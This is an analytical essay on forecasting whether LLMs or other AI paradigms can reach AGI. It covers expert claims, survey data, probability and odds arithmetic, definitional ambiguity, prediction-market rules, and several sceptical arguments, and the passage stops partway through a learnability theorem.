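# How confident can a forecaster be that an AI paradigm will not reach AGI?

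## What a near-zero forecast about a paradigm claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches humans across the full range of intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, and there is no generally accepted test for it. Researchers have pursued AGI through several paradigms, meaning families of AI methods that share a core technique. The leading paradigm was once hand-written symbolic rules and is now the large language model (LLM), a neural network that first learns to predict text and then usually goes through further training. Many products are LLM-based systems, which combine an LLM with tools, memory or other parts.

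People disagree about whether LLMs can lead to AGI, and some think the chance is zero or close to it. That is a claim about probability even when they give no number. In conversation, people may say "no chance" to mean either 5% or one in a million, though the first is 50,000 times the second. Below, "near-zero" means a probability above zero but under about 1%.

### The claims and their dates

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is probably the best-known sceptic about LLMs. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying in a May 2025 interview that reaching human-level AI by just scaling up LLMs is "just not going to happen". He dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence quite specialised, so he says "human-level AI" instead. On 1 April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that hundreds of billions of dollars rest on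 the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, and he called that expectation "complete BS". The phrase "dead end" in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) is the university's paraphrase.

LeCun's statements from the autumn of 2026 add less to the forecast than their headlines suggest. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), dated 1 October, is about danger, which is a different question from whether a paradigm reaches AGI. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), dated 30 November, describes an interview clip of uncertain date. In it, LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, since a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as such training uses. "Never" is as strong as a forecast gets, but LeCun's claim doesn't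 cover systems that also learn from images or from trial and error.

In October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short AGI timelines, gave both a probability and a deadline, which LeCun's statements lack. Bouchard gave AGI "significantly less than a 0.1% chance" of arriving within seven years, by 2032, arguing that LLMs will not scale to AGI and that a successor could hardly mature in time. Bouchard considered this less likely than Jill Stein winning the US presidency for the Green Party in 2028, and also claimed more than 95% confidence in the judgement. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the 0.1% should already include the chance of AGI arriving if the judgement is wrong.

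People on the other side are just as sure. Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, said in the spring of 2026 that it is "extremely clear that we are going to have AGI within the next couple years", a claim R&D World presented alongside the objections of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go is over and that "it is going to go to AGI". By September he was saying that humanity had already entered the AGI era, according to IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026). His remark in the spring that he is "70 to 80% there" describes how much of the distance he thinks the field has covered, not a probability.

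On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Tesla Mag's *La superintelligence arrive* (2026) reports that independent proof-checking programs accepted the proof, although mathematicians cannot yet explain why the theorem is true. Elon Musk concluded that superintelligence had arrived, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he gave no specific evidence. LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, a task most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours; NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) has the full reply. Both men were describing the present, and neither gave a probability.

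These positions conflict less than they seem to. LeCun rules out one technique without setting a date, while Bouchard rules out every technique up to a certain date. Brockman and Bouchard could both claim in 2032 to have been right, because they define AGI differently. Brockman means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task that a person does on a computer, though he expects it to be "jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at certain simple ones. Bouchard's AGI must also match humans in reliability, in learning from few examples and in coping with new problems.

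Both camps also have money at stake. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion for a rival approach, and Brockman's company depends on LLMs. Either of them could still be right, but their public statements may not match the probabilities they privately hold.

### What a wider group of researchers thinks

A few famous people are a poor sample of a field. Sceptics most readily cite a survey in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed the society's community alongside its own study (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research; 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19%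 in Europe.

Bouchard, among others, has cited this result as a finding about LLMs, and The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, also narrows it to them. The item covered scaling up all current approaches, not just LLMs, and left out adding new ideas to them. In the answers on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. Someone with that view can doubt scaling and still expect an LLM combined with a symbolic reasoner to make a lot of progress.

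The 76% may also be a share of only those respondents who chose to answer the questions on AGI, because AAAI let them pick their themes. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), where the panel warned of self-selection. AAAI published the answers in March 2025, so they cannot reflect anything that happened later.

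Even if all 475 respondents had answered yesterday, "unlikely" would be a far weaker claim than "near zero". Someone who thinks the probability is 20% can honestly tick "unlikely", and someone who thinks it is 5% can tick "very unlikely". Even if we favour the sceptics by assuming that the 76% all meant 1% and the other 24% meant 50%, the average would be about 13%. The survey is decent evidence that most respondents had doubts about scaling, but it does not support a forecast of 0.1%.

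### Credence, calibration and odds

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. It describes the person's belief, so two people can hold different credences about the same paradigm without either making an arithmetic error. Forecasters can still be poorly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of a hundred different events, roughly ten of them happen.

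Calibration can only be measured over a set of forecasts. When a single event doesn't happen, that fits a probability of 10% almost as well as it fits one in a million, so small probabilities need very long records to support them. If a forecaster gave each of 100 independent events a 0.1% chance and the real rate were 1%, ten times the forecast, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them happened. It takes about 3,000 forecasts, with none of the events happening, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. For one in a million, it takes about three million. Nobody has a record like that on AI paradigms, because there have been only a handful of them. A forecaster who goes as low as 0.1% therefore has to be relying on an argument about how the technology works.

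Odds express the same credence as a ratio, the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false. A credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99; 10% is 1 to 9. The reason to bother with them is that they make Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, a matter of one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say a forecaster gives 1% to the claim that LLM-based systems will lead to AGI. Some system then passes a demanding test. The forecaster judges that this had a 50% chance of happening by now if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds go from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, which is a credence of 10/109, or about 9%. The claim remains improbable, but it is no longer near zero,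 and one observation was enough to do that. (A credence of exactly zero would not have moved, since zero times ten is zero.)

### From 10% to one in a million

The table applies the same arithmetic to four credences that a speaker might round off to "it won't happen". The third column gives how many of 1,000 equally confident forecasts the speaker should expect to get wrong. The last column gives the total likelihood ratio needed to raise the speaker's credence to 50%.

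| Credence that the paradigm leads to AGI | Odds against | Expected errors in 1,000 such forecasts | Credence after one observation with a likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 100 | 53% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 10 | 9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 1 | 1% | 999 |
| One in a million | 999,999 to 1 | 0.001 | 0.001% | 999,999 |

A forecaster who makes one such judgement every day, each on a separate question as hard as this one, and gives each a 10% chance of being wrong expects an error about every ten days. At 1%, the forecaster expects three or four errors a year. At 0.1%, the errors are a little less than three years apart, and at one in a million, about 2,700 years apart. Many experts could honestly claim a 10% error rate in their own field, and a careful one could perhaps claim 1%. A one-in-a-million error rate is hard to believe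 for any question about what future engineers will manage to build.

As the columns on evidence show, a forecaster at 10% is one strong observation away from thinking AGI through this paradigm more likely than not. A forecaster at one in a million would need six independent observations of the same strength to reach even odds, and after the first would still report a probability near zero. So a forecaster who gives a very low number is also predicting that they won't encounter such a run of evidence.

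The same applies to the confident optimist. If Brockman's "extremely clear" means 99%, he is giving AGI a 1% chance of failing to arrive within a couple of years, and he should expect to be wrong about once in a hundred forecasts made with that confidence. If he means 90%, his claim is much weaker, and he should expect to be wrong about ten times in a hundred.

### Funding and preparation

LeCun's complaint at Brown was about investment, and Marcus makes a similar one. In a lecture of October 2025 that R&D World quotes, he said that society is placing "literally a trillion dollar bet" on the premise that AGI is close. Whether the bet is foolish depends on the number. Take an investor who puts in $200 billion and gets a return only if LLMs reach human level. At a credence of 10% the investment breaks even on average if success would be worth $2 trillion, which is a great deal of money but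 not an absurd sum for a technology that could do most office work. At 0.1% success would have to be worth $200 trillion, more than the whole world economy produces in a year. LeCun's harsh verdict on the investors follows easily from the second credence and not from the first, and he hasn't said which is nearer his own. (The real case is kinder to investors than this example, since LLMs earn revenue well short of human level.)

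The number also bears on how a laboratory divides its effort. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI shut down its video-generation product because it lacked the computing power to pursue both that branch and the GPT series, its main line of language models. When Kantrowitz asked whether the company might miss something by doubling down on text models, Brockman replied "absolutely, yes" and said that one has to make a bet. That answer fits 80% or 90% confidence better than it fits a belief that the question is "definitively answered". OpenAI has kept the video research going for robotics, which suggests that people there still see some value in a hedge.

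The low end of the probability scale matters most for preparation. Suppose a government could spend $500 million on safety research and emergency planning that would avert $100 billion in losses if AGI arrived through the current paradigm, and would otherwise achieve nothing. The figures are hypothetical, but decisions of this kind are common. At a credence of 10% the programme is worth $10 billion on average, and at 1% it is worth $1 billion, twice its cost. At 0.1% it is worth $100 million, so the government should decline, and at one in a million it is worth $100,000. The programme breaks even at 0.5%. An official deciding whether to fund it learns little from hearing that most researchers think AGI is unlikely by this route, or that a famous researcher says it is not going to happen, because both statements are compatible with credences above and below 0.5%.

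## Defining the paradigm, the goal and the date

A forecaster can raise the probability of "LLMs leading to AGI" from 0.5% to 25% just by changing what the phrase means. It leaves open which systems count as LLMs, how much of the eventual AGI they have to supply, how capable that AGI must be, and when it must arrive. Sceptics and optimists tend to fill these gaps differently, so a good part of their disagreement, though not all of it, may be about words. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree widely even when they share a definition.

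### What counts as an LLM, and what it has to do

People use "LLMs" for at least four classes of system. In the narrowest class, models learn only from text, and engineers improve them by making them larger. Multimodal models also learn from images, sound or video. LLM-based systems add reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success), tools such as a web browser, and a memory that outlasts one conversation. The broadest class is deep learning, which covers any neural network with many layers, whether or not it involves language.

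The leading laboratories now sell LLM-based systems, so a claim about text-only models covers an approach that hardly anyone still pursues. Yet sceptical arguments often apply best to those models. According to Brown University, LeCun contrasts LLMs with "world models", which predict the results of an action and so can be used for planning. These would have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, which LLM developers tend to ignore. This serious objection to text-only models is weaker against models that already take in images and sound.

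In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. He arranges AI methods as a family tree, in which today's chatbots descend from the transformer, a 2017 network design, and the transformer descends from deep learning. On Alexander's account, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning but not from LLMs, while Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. LeCun could therefore consistently give LLMs a 1% chance of producing the first AGI and deep learning a 90% chance. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a similar distinction but was more hopeful about the current approach. This commenter wouldn't be surprised if AGI were fewer than ten additions like "Thinking Mode" away, but would be surprised if it needed something other than deep learning.

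"Lead to" is also ambiguous. An LLM might be enough on its own. It might be the core of the first AGI, doing most of the reasoning and planning while other parts fetch information or check the output. Or it might be one component, such as the part that puts into English a plan made elsewhere. The creator of *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, chose the second meaning. An LLM combined with memory, image models, evaluators and clever prompting would still count. If Google reached AGI with something like AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and used an LLM only to write the answers, that would not count.

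### One forecaster, five numbers

A hypothetical forecaster defines AGI as a system that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs as well as a typical professional, and sets the deadline at the end of 2040. The table shows this forecaster's credence that the first AGI will arrive by then and belong to the class in each row. Each class includes those in the rows above it.

| The first AGI is ... | New in this row | Credence |
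|---|---|---|
| a text-only model working alone | | 0.5% |
| or a multimodal model working alone | learning from images, sound and video | 3% |
| or a system with an LLM as its core | reinforcement learning, tools, memory | 25% |
| or a system with any deep learning as its core | for example, a world model that is not an LLM | 50% |
| or any other AI system | for example, a core of symbolic rules | 55% |

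All five numbers come from one set of beliefs. The forecaster gives 0.5% to text-only models, 2.5% to multimodal models working alone, 22% to LLMs that need the additions, 25% to other kinds of deep learning, 5% to everything else, and the remaining 45% to no AGI by 2040. A journalist could accurately report the forecaster's probability for LLMs as 0.5% if the term covers only text-only models, or as 25% if it covers all of the first three groups.

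Widening a class can't lower its probability, because everything that made the narrow claim true also makes the wide one true. If every system in class A is also in class B, then

P(B) = P(A) + P(B but not A),

and the last term is never below zero. The same holds for the relations, since an LLM that suffices alone is also the core, and a core is also a component. Counting multimodal models as LLMs, our forecaster might say 3% for "alone", 25% for "core" and 40% for "component". Anyone who gives the narrower claim the higher number has made a mistake, whatever the facts about AI turn out to be.

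The rule only works if the wider class contains the narrower one and nothing else in the forecast changes. Neither "transformer" nor "LLM" contains the other, because a transformer trained only on video is not an LLM, and engineers can build an LLM from other kinds of layer. A forecaster who moves from text-only models to LLM-based systems while also raising the bar for AGI may reasonably give a lower probability of reaching it.

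The choice of row can change the decision. The government programme in the earlier example broke even at 0.5%, this forecaster's estimate for text-only models. But emergency planning has to deal with the systems that laboratories are building. The forecaster's estimate for those is 25%, which would make the programme worth fifty times its cost.

### Can ever, will by a date, will be first

Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* resolves "yes" if an architecture that is unambiguously both an LLM and an AGI exists in principle, even if nobody builds it. It must be possible to train and run the architecture with all the computing power in the world when the market opened. One working example would be enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires broad agreement that no such architecture exists, even among those nobody has tried. One commenter wrote that the question "would probably never resolve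 to no".

On Manifold, the price rose from 48% in December 2024 to 60% in February 2025 and 74% in June. These prices are not a reliable measure of the probability that LLMs will produce AGI. The market's creator pointed out that a "yes" would probably come sooner than a "no", which gives traders who dislike waiting a reason to bet on "yes". Traders who expect AGI to kill everyone have the opposite bias, since they would not live to collect their winnings. The market was also thin enough for a single bet of 500 units of play money to move the price from 40% to 65%.

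Another commenter suggested setting a transformer's weights so that, run in a loop, it would work through every possible computer program, including any that are AGIs. The creator then added a requirement that the system be usefully intelligent, which rules out one that takes 1,000 years to answer a question. A question about whether a paradigm "can ever" reach AGI needs a limit on time and computing power, or a trick like this may settle it.

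The claim that a paradigm will reach AGI by a given date is stronger than the claim that it can ever do so. LLMs might be capable of AGI and still not get there by 2040, because funding runs out or laboratories switch to something better. The claim that a paradigm will be the first to reach AGI, by that date, is stronger still, since another paradigm could get there sooner. One person can consistently assign 60% to "can ever", 25% to "by 2040" and 1% to "by 2030". An argument that progress is too slow supports the 1% but does not affect the 60%, while a sound argument that LLMs lack some necessary ability lowers all three.

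Manifold's market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in February 2026. If there is no AGI by 2049, the market resolves "N/A" and nobody wins or loses, so the 44% is the probability that the first AGI is a transformer given that AGI arrives by then. To get the probability that the first AGI arrives by 2049 and is a transformer, a forecaster has to multiply the 44% by the chance of AGI by 2049. If that chance is 70%, the result is 31%, and if it is 30%, the result is 13%.

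Conditional forecasts like this one can also fall with a later deadline. Suppose someone gives 10% to AGI by 2030 and 8% to transformer AGI by 2030. If AGI does arrive by 2030, the probability that it is a transformer is then 80%. If the same person gives 60% to AGI by 2049 and 26% to transformer AGI by 2049, the conditional probability falls to 43%, even though the probability of transformer AGI has more than tripled. A sceptic could cite the fall and an optimist the rise, but both result from the later deadline rather than from new evidence about transformers.

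### Hybrids

The transformer market has an unusually careful rule for mixed designs. Transformers combine information from different parts of their input mainly through an operation called attention, while rival designs use other operations, such as recurrence, which processes the input step by step. A hybrid counts as a transformer if attention does more than half of this mixing, measured by the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the relevant layers. A system of several models counts if the one that does most of the reasoning and planning is a transformer. If public information doesn't settle a case, the classification depends on whether the developer markets the system as a transformer or as something new.

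This rule is precise as written, but it depends on parameter counts that a company may well keep secret, in which case the outcome could depend on a press release. The 50% threshold is also a poor guide to what people care about, because models at 49% and 51% might be almost identical in ability and danger. The rule is still much better than none, since traders can at least see in advance what they are betting on.

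Broader definitions of the paradigm have fewer borderline cases. Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, uses the broadest of the four readings. In October 2024, the 267 forecasters gave a median probability of 95% and a mean of 84.8%, and the forecast had barely changed a month later. These figures are two years old. The gap between median and mean suggests that a minority had serious doubts. If the upper half of the forecasters averaged 97%, the lower half must have averaged about 73%. Even so, the typical forecaster was nearly sure of deep learning, while traders on Manifold at the time were split about evenly on whether LLMs could ever reach AGI. Much of the apparent doubt about "the current paradigm" may therefore be doubt about LLMs, which are only one branch of it.

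### "Unless you change the architecture"

LeCun has not always qualified his claim in the same way. In April 2024, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024), he said that most human knowledge is not language, so LLMs "can never reach human-level intelligence — unless you change the architecture". Fortune (2025) quotes him with the qualifier "just by scaling LLMs". His remark at Brown about investors had no qualifier, and in one respect it is the boldest of the three, because those investors are paying for LLM-based systems with all their additions. The other two statements leave open the possibility that an LLM could succeed if it were changed enough.

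The condition "unless you change the architecture" makes the claim precise if LeCun says beforehand which changes count. He partly did this in 2024 by describing his alternative, a world model that plans towards goals that humans set. If AGI then came from a transformer trained first to predict text and later, through practice, to use tools, with nothing resembling a world model added, LeCun would clearly have been wrong.

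Many likelier cases are less clear. His argument is about data, but he makes an exception for changes of architecture, and engineers can train the same transformer on video without changing its architecture. He also listed persistent memory among the abilities that current systems lack, but did not say whether attaching a database to an LLM would count as a change of architecture. If he can decide such cases after the fact, he can call any success an exception, which makes his claim unfalsifiable and a probability near zero useless as a forecast.

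In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus classifies Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules. He points to a part of the program that is largely one long if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He says he has recommended this combination for 25 years, so he can't have invented the category to explain away Claude Code. But it means his doubts about "pure" LLMs don't apply to Claude Code's successors. A reader in Astral Codex Ten's comments went further, agreeing that LLMs are intrinsically limited but saying that current AIs "are no longer LLMs". On that usage, a near-zero forecast for LLMs is compatible with AGI arriving next year from any company normally called an LLM company.

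Optimists can make the opposite mistake and credit the paradigm with whatever works. One trader expected the question of whether LLMs are capable of AGI to resolve "yes" as soon as AGI existed, whether in 5 years or 50. The question's actual rule excludes AGI of other kinds, but the trader may well have predicted correctly how people will behave. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay arguing that a much more powerful paradigm remains undiscovered, lists several popular replies, including that a new paradigm "would just be another variety of ML" (machine learning). Someone who forecast that machine learning would lead to AGI can fairly give that reply, but someone who forecast that LLMs would do so concedes the point by giving it. Similarly, if LeCun's company built an AGI around a world model and used an LLM for conversation, calling this a victory for LLMs would reduce the claim to saying that AGI will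 include an LLM somewhere.

Both sides can avoid confusion by classifying awkward cases, such as Claude Code or a world model with an LLM attached, before they forecast. Otherwise, they might be predicting the same event without realizing it. For example, if a descendant of Claude Code became the first AGI, Marcus could call it a win for neurosymbolic AI and an LLM enthusiast could call it a win for LLMs.

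### How high the bar for AGI is

The AGI definitions that Sarma and colleagues collected differ enormously in difficulty. OpenAI's charter speaks of "most economically valuable work", leaving open which work and how much of it. A more demanding definition requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead score systems on ten areas of human cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 got 27% on that scale and GPT-5 got 57%, with serious gaps in long-term memory. (These are scores, not probabilities of AGI.)

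Survey answers depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this 69-year gap to deployment, which takes time after the capability exists, and part to framing. The RAND review defines high-level machine intelligence inconsistently, in one place as outperforming humans at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical person.

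The forecast also depends on how the definition of AGI combines with the choice of paradigm. As The Decoder describes it, Metaculus's stronger definition includes an adversarial Turing test, in which the questioner tries to expose the machine, and robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions. No text-only model working alone can assemble a car, so a forecaster who applies this definition to text-only models gets a probability near zero from the definitions alone. If AGI were defined as doing office work on a computer, the forecaster would need an argument to justify a probability that low.

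The Manifold question on "tweaking" LLMs sets one of the weaker standards, requiring an average adult's common sense and a pass on a recognised AGI benchmark, such as a general Turing test. In May 2026 the question stood at 19%, but only 27 people had traded. The date is 2030, but the question's creator promised to extend the duration "as needed", so it isn't really a deadline.

A definition can also sound strict without settling whether a system qualifies. Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company*, a question about firms that mainly sell access to their models, requires a single model that can solve "any Human-complete task", a term that one commenter had to search for online. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting sites need criteria someone can check, which usually narrows the target and so probably makes the forecast dates earlier. That drawback is worth accepting, provided nobody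 reports the result as a forecast about AGI in a broader sense.

### A forecast that someone can settle

A forecast quoted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten is nearly specific enough. It gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, with AGI defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. One reader wanted to turn this into a bet on employment in knowledge work. But employment also depends on how fast firms adopt a system, and Sarma and colleagues point out that factories took two to four decades to get the full benefit of electricity. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. A forecaster should therefore say whether the forecast is about a system existing, being widely used, or affecting society.

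The forecast of 25% by 2027 also doesn't name a paradigm or a judge. A complete version can still fit in one sentence, provided the forecaster attaches the list of jobs and the rulings on awkward cases. In the version below, the forecaster replaces the words in italics:

> There is a 25% probability that three referees named in advance will confirm both of the following by 31 December 2040: an AI system can do 90% of the jobs on the attached list of knowledge work as well as a typical professional, and a neural network trained first to predict text, alone or together with images and sound, does most of that system's reasoning and planning. If they have not confirmed both by then, the forecast resolves as "no".

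## Checking arguments that a paradigm cannot reach AGI

The arguments behind near-zero forecasts range from theorems to a few lines of arithmetic from a lecture, but a forecaster can check them all in the same way. The first step is to list the premises, including any that the speaker left out because they seemed obvious. The second is to work out which systems and tasks the conclusion strictly covers, and whether "cannot" means never or not yet. The last is to compare the conclusion with the forecast's paradigm, bar for AGI and date. If the forecast goes further than the conclusion, someone has to supply another premise and defend it.

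It also helps to identify which kind of impossibility an argument is about. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy distinguishes five: no computer could do the task; a computer could do it, but only by running for an impossibly long time; a fast program for the task exists, but the system couldn't learn it from any feasible amount of data; the system's design can't express such a program; or the task isn't a computation. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments are really about learning, even when they sound like one of the others. This matters to a forecaster because limits on learning depend on data and training methods, and engineers keep changing both.

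Guerzhoy also separates "is intractable", which needs a proof, from "may be intractable", which is a conjecture. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thinking requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly working out which beliefs an event leaves unchanged. Guerzhoy counts this argument as "may be intractable" because, although the frame problem is intractable in the general case, nobody claims that people always solve it exactly.

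That example suggests that a forecaster can also easily check an argument by applying it to something that already works. If the premises also imply that people can't think, at least one of them is false, even if it's hard to say which.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text that trains an LLM with what a small child sees. As 杨 sets out the figures, a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about three bytes each. A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, and about 2 megabytes a second pass through the optic nerve. So, taking the upper figure for text:

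text: 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The two totals are about the same, but the text is nearly everything publicly available on the internet, whereas the child will keep taking in more visual data.

The arithmetic is fine, but it doesn't establish that text alone will never be enough. If only the number of bytes mattered, a text-only model would already match a four-year-old. LeCun also needs two premises: that text records only a narrow, abstract part of what people know, leaving out most of what a child learns about objects, causes and space, and that AGI requires this knowledge. The second premise is more plausible if AGI has to assemble a car than if it only has to do office work.

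People who are blind from birth receive none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, yet some become lawyers and mathematicians, which is evidence against the argument. They do have hearing, touch and a body that moves through the world, so LeCun could restate his case in terms of physical interaction. This would be a better argument, but the optic nerve figure would no longer be relevant to it.

Vision is also repetitive, because one moment looks much like the next, while text is already condensed. This objection to LeCun's comparison doesn't help the case for LLMs much. If most of the visual data is redundant, the child is learning from far less than 10¹⁴ bytes and is an even better learner than the comparison suggests.

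By the same arithmetic, though, developers who train models on video will not run short of bytes. LeCun said in a February 2026 speech that 10¹⁴ bytes is about 30 minutes of YouTube uploads, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. A day of uploads would then hold 48 times as much data as a child sees in four years.

For these models, LeCun gave the same audience a separate premise, that generative methods work for language because it is discrete but "fail for continuous, noisy data". A generative model learns by predicting the data itself. With text, it can assign a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible next words. Nobody can list every possible next second of a street scene in the same way, and many of the differences between them, such as how the leaves move, don't matter. LeCun would rather have a model predict an abstract summary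 of what happens next.

He may be right about that, but only experiments can settle which training methods work, and counting bytes doesn't help. His claim also doesn't cover every multimodal model, since engineers can train a model to take in images and predict only text. Guerzhoy reads LeCun's case for world models in a similar way. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a network can probably represent a world model, but we don't yet know whether it can learn one from text alone.

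A system that never sees an image can still learn from more than the text people have written. If it practises programming, it can run its code and learn from the result as often as its developers can afford. This won't teach it how a cup falls, but it means the 10¹⁴ bytes don't limit what the system can learn.

Under a demanding definition of AGI, the data argument gives good support for a credence below 1% that text-only models working alone will reach AGI, but much less support for a low credence that the LLM-based systems laboratories now build will do so.

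### Errors that accumulate

In lectures from 2023 onwards, LeCun has also argued from the way LLMs write. An LLM produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that every step has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, and that the steps are independent. The probability of getting through n steps is then

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With a 1% error rate per step, the model gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. Better engineering seems only to postpone the failure, because even with a 0.1% error rate, the model gets through 10,000 steps only about 0.005% of the time.

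The formula is correct, but it depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of the steps in one task out of ten, and no errors in the other nine. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes 90% of tasks with 1,000 steps. A forecaster who knows only the average error rate can't tell whether the success rate is 90% or 0.004%.

The formula also assumes that every error is fatal, but in practice a system may notice and fix a mistake before it does any harm. The table keeps the 1% error rate and the assumption of independence, and varies the share of errors that the system catches in time.

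| Errors caught and fixed | Errors left, per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 90% | 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 99% | 90% |

Frequent testing can do better still. Suppose the system splits its 1,000 steps into 100 stages of ten, and a perfectly reliable test shows after each stage whether the work is right. Each stage succeeds about 90% of the time, and the system repeats the ones that fail. It will almost certainly finish, after about 1,100 steps on average, without any improvement in the model. If the test came only at the end, the system would need about 23,000 attempts at the whole task on average.

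So the argument depends mainly on how well the system, or something around it, can detect mistakes. Programmers can run code, and mathematicians can have software check a formal proof. Nobody has a comparable test for a business strategy or a work of history. A model that reviews its own essay may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a mistake and so fail to notice it. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger for this kind of work than for programming or formal mathematics.

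People also make mistakes, yet they finish projects that involve many thousands of decisions. Engineers make errors when they design a bridge, but colleagues check the drawings, and some errors turn out not to matter. If the formula proved that anything with a steady error rate can't complete long tasks, it would also prove that people can't design bridges.

Part of the argument still holds, as the last column of the table suggests. At any fixed rate of uncaught errors, the system will probably fail if the task is long enough. Making the task ten times as long without losing reliability means cutting that rate to about a tenth. To justify a near-zero forecast for LLM-based systems, a forecaster would need evidence that developers won't reduce the rate enough for the projects that AGI has to handle. Measurements of long tasks provide more direct evidence of this than the formula does.

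### A theorem about learning human behaviour

A proof that machine learning can't produce AGI would settle the matter, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They assume, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples of human behaviour from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the data contain no errors. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

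The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves at least slightly like a person. Let n be the number of bits it takes to describe a situation, B the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The program's algorithm A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 3 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 0.3% of the time, and the algorithm has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin can be tiny, provided it doesn't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d as the situations get more complex. The learning method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast.

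Even with these concessions, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on unproven conjectures that nearly all computer scientists believe.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be intractable. Someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to decide which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could run it on these examples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, one would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. This would solve the intractable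 problem quickly, so the fast learning method can't exist.

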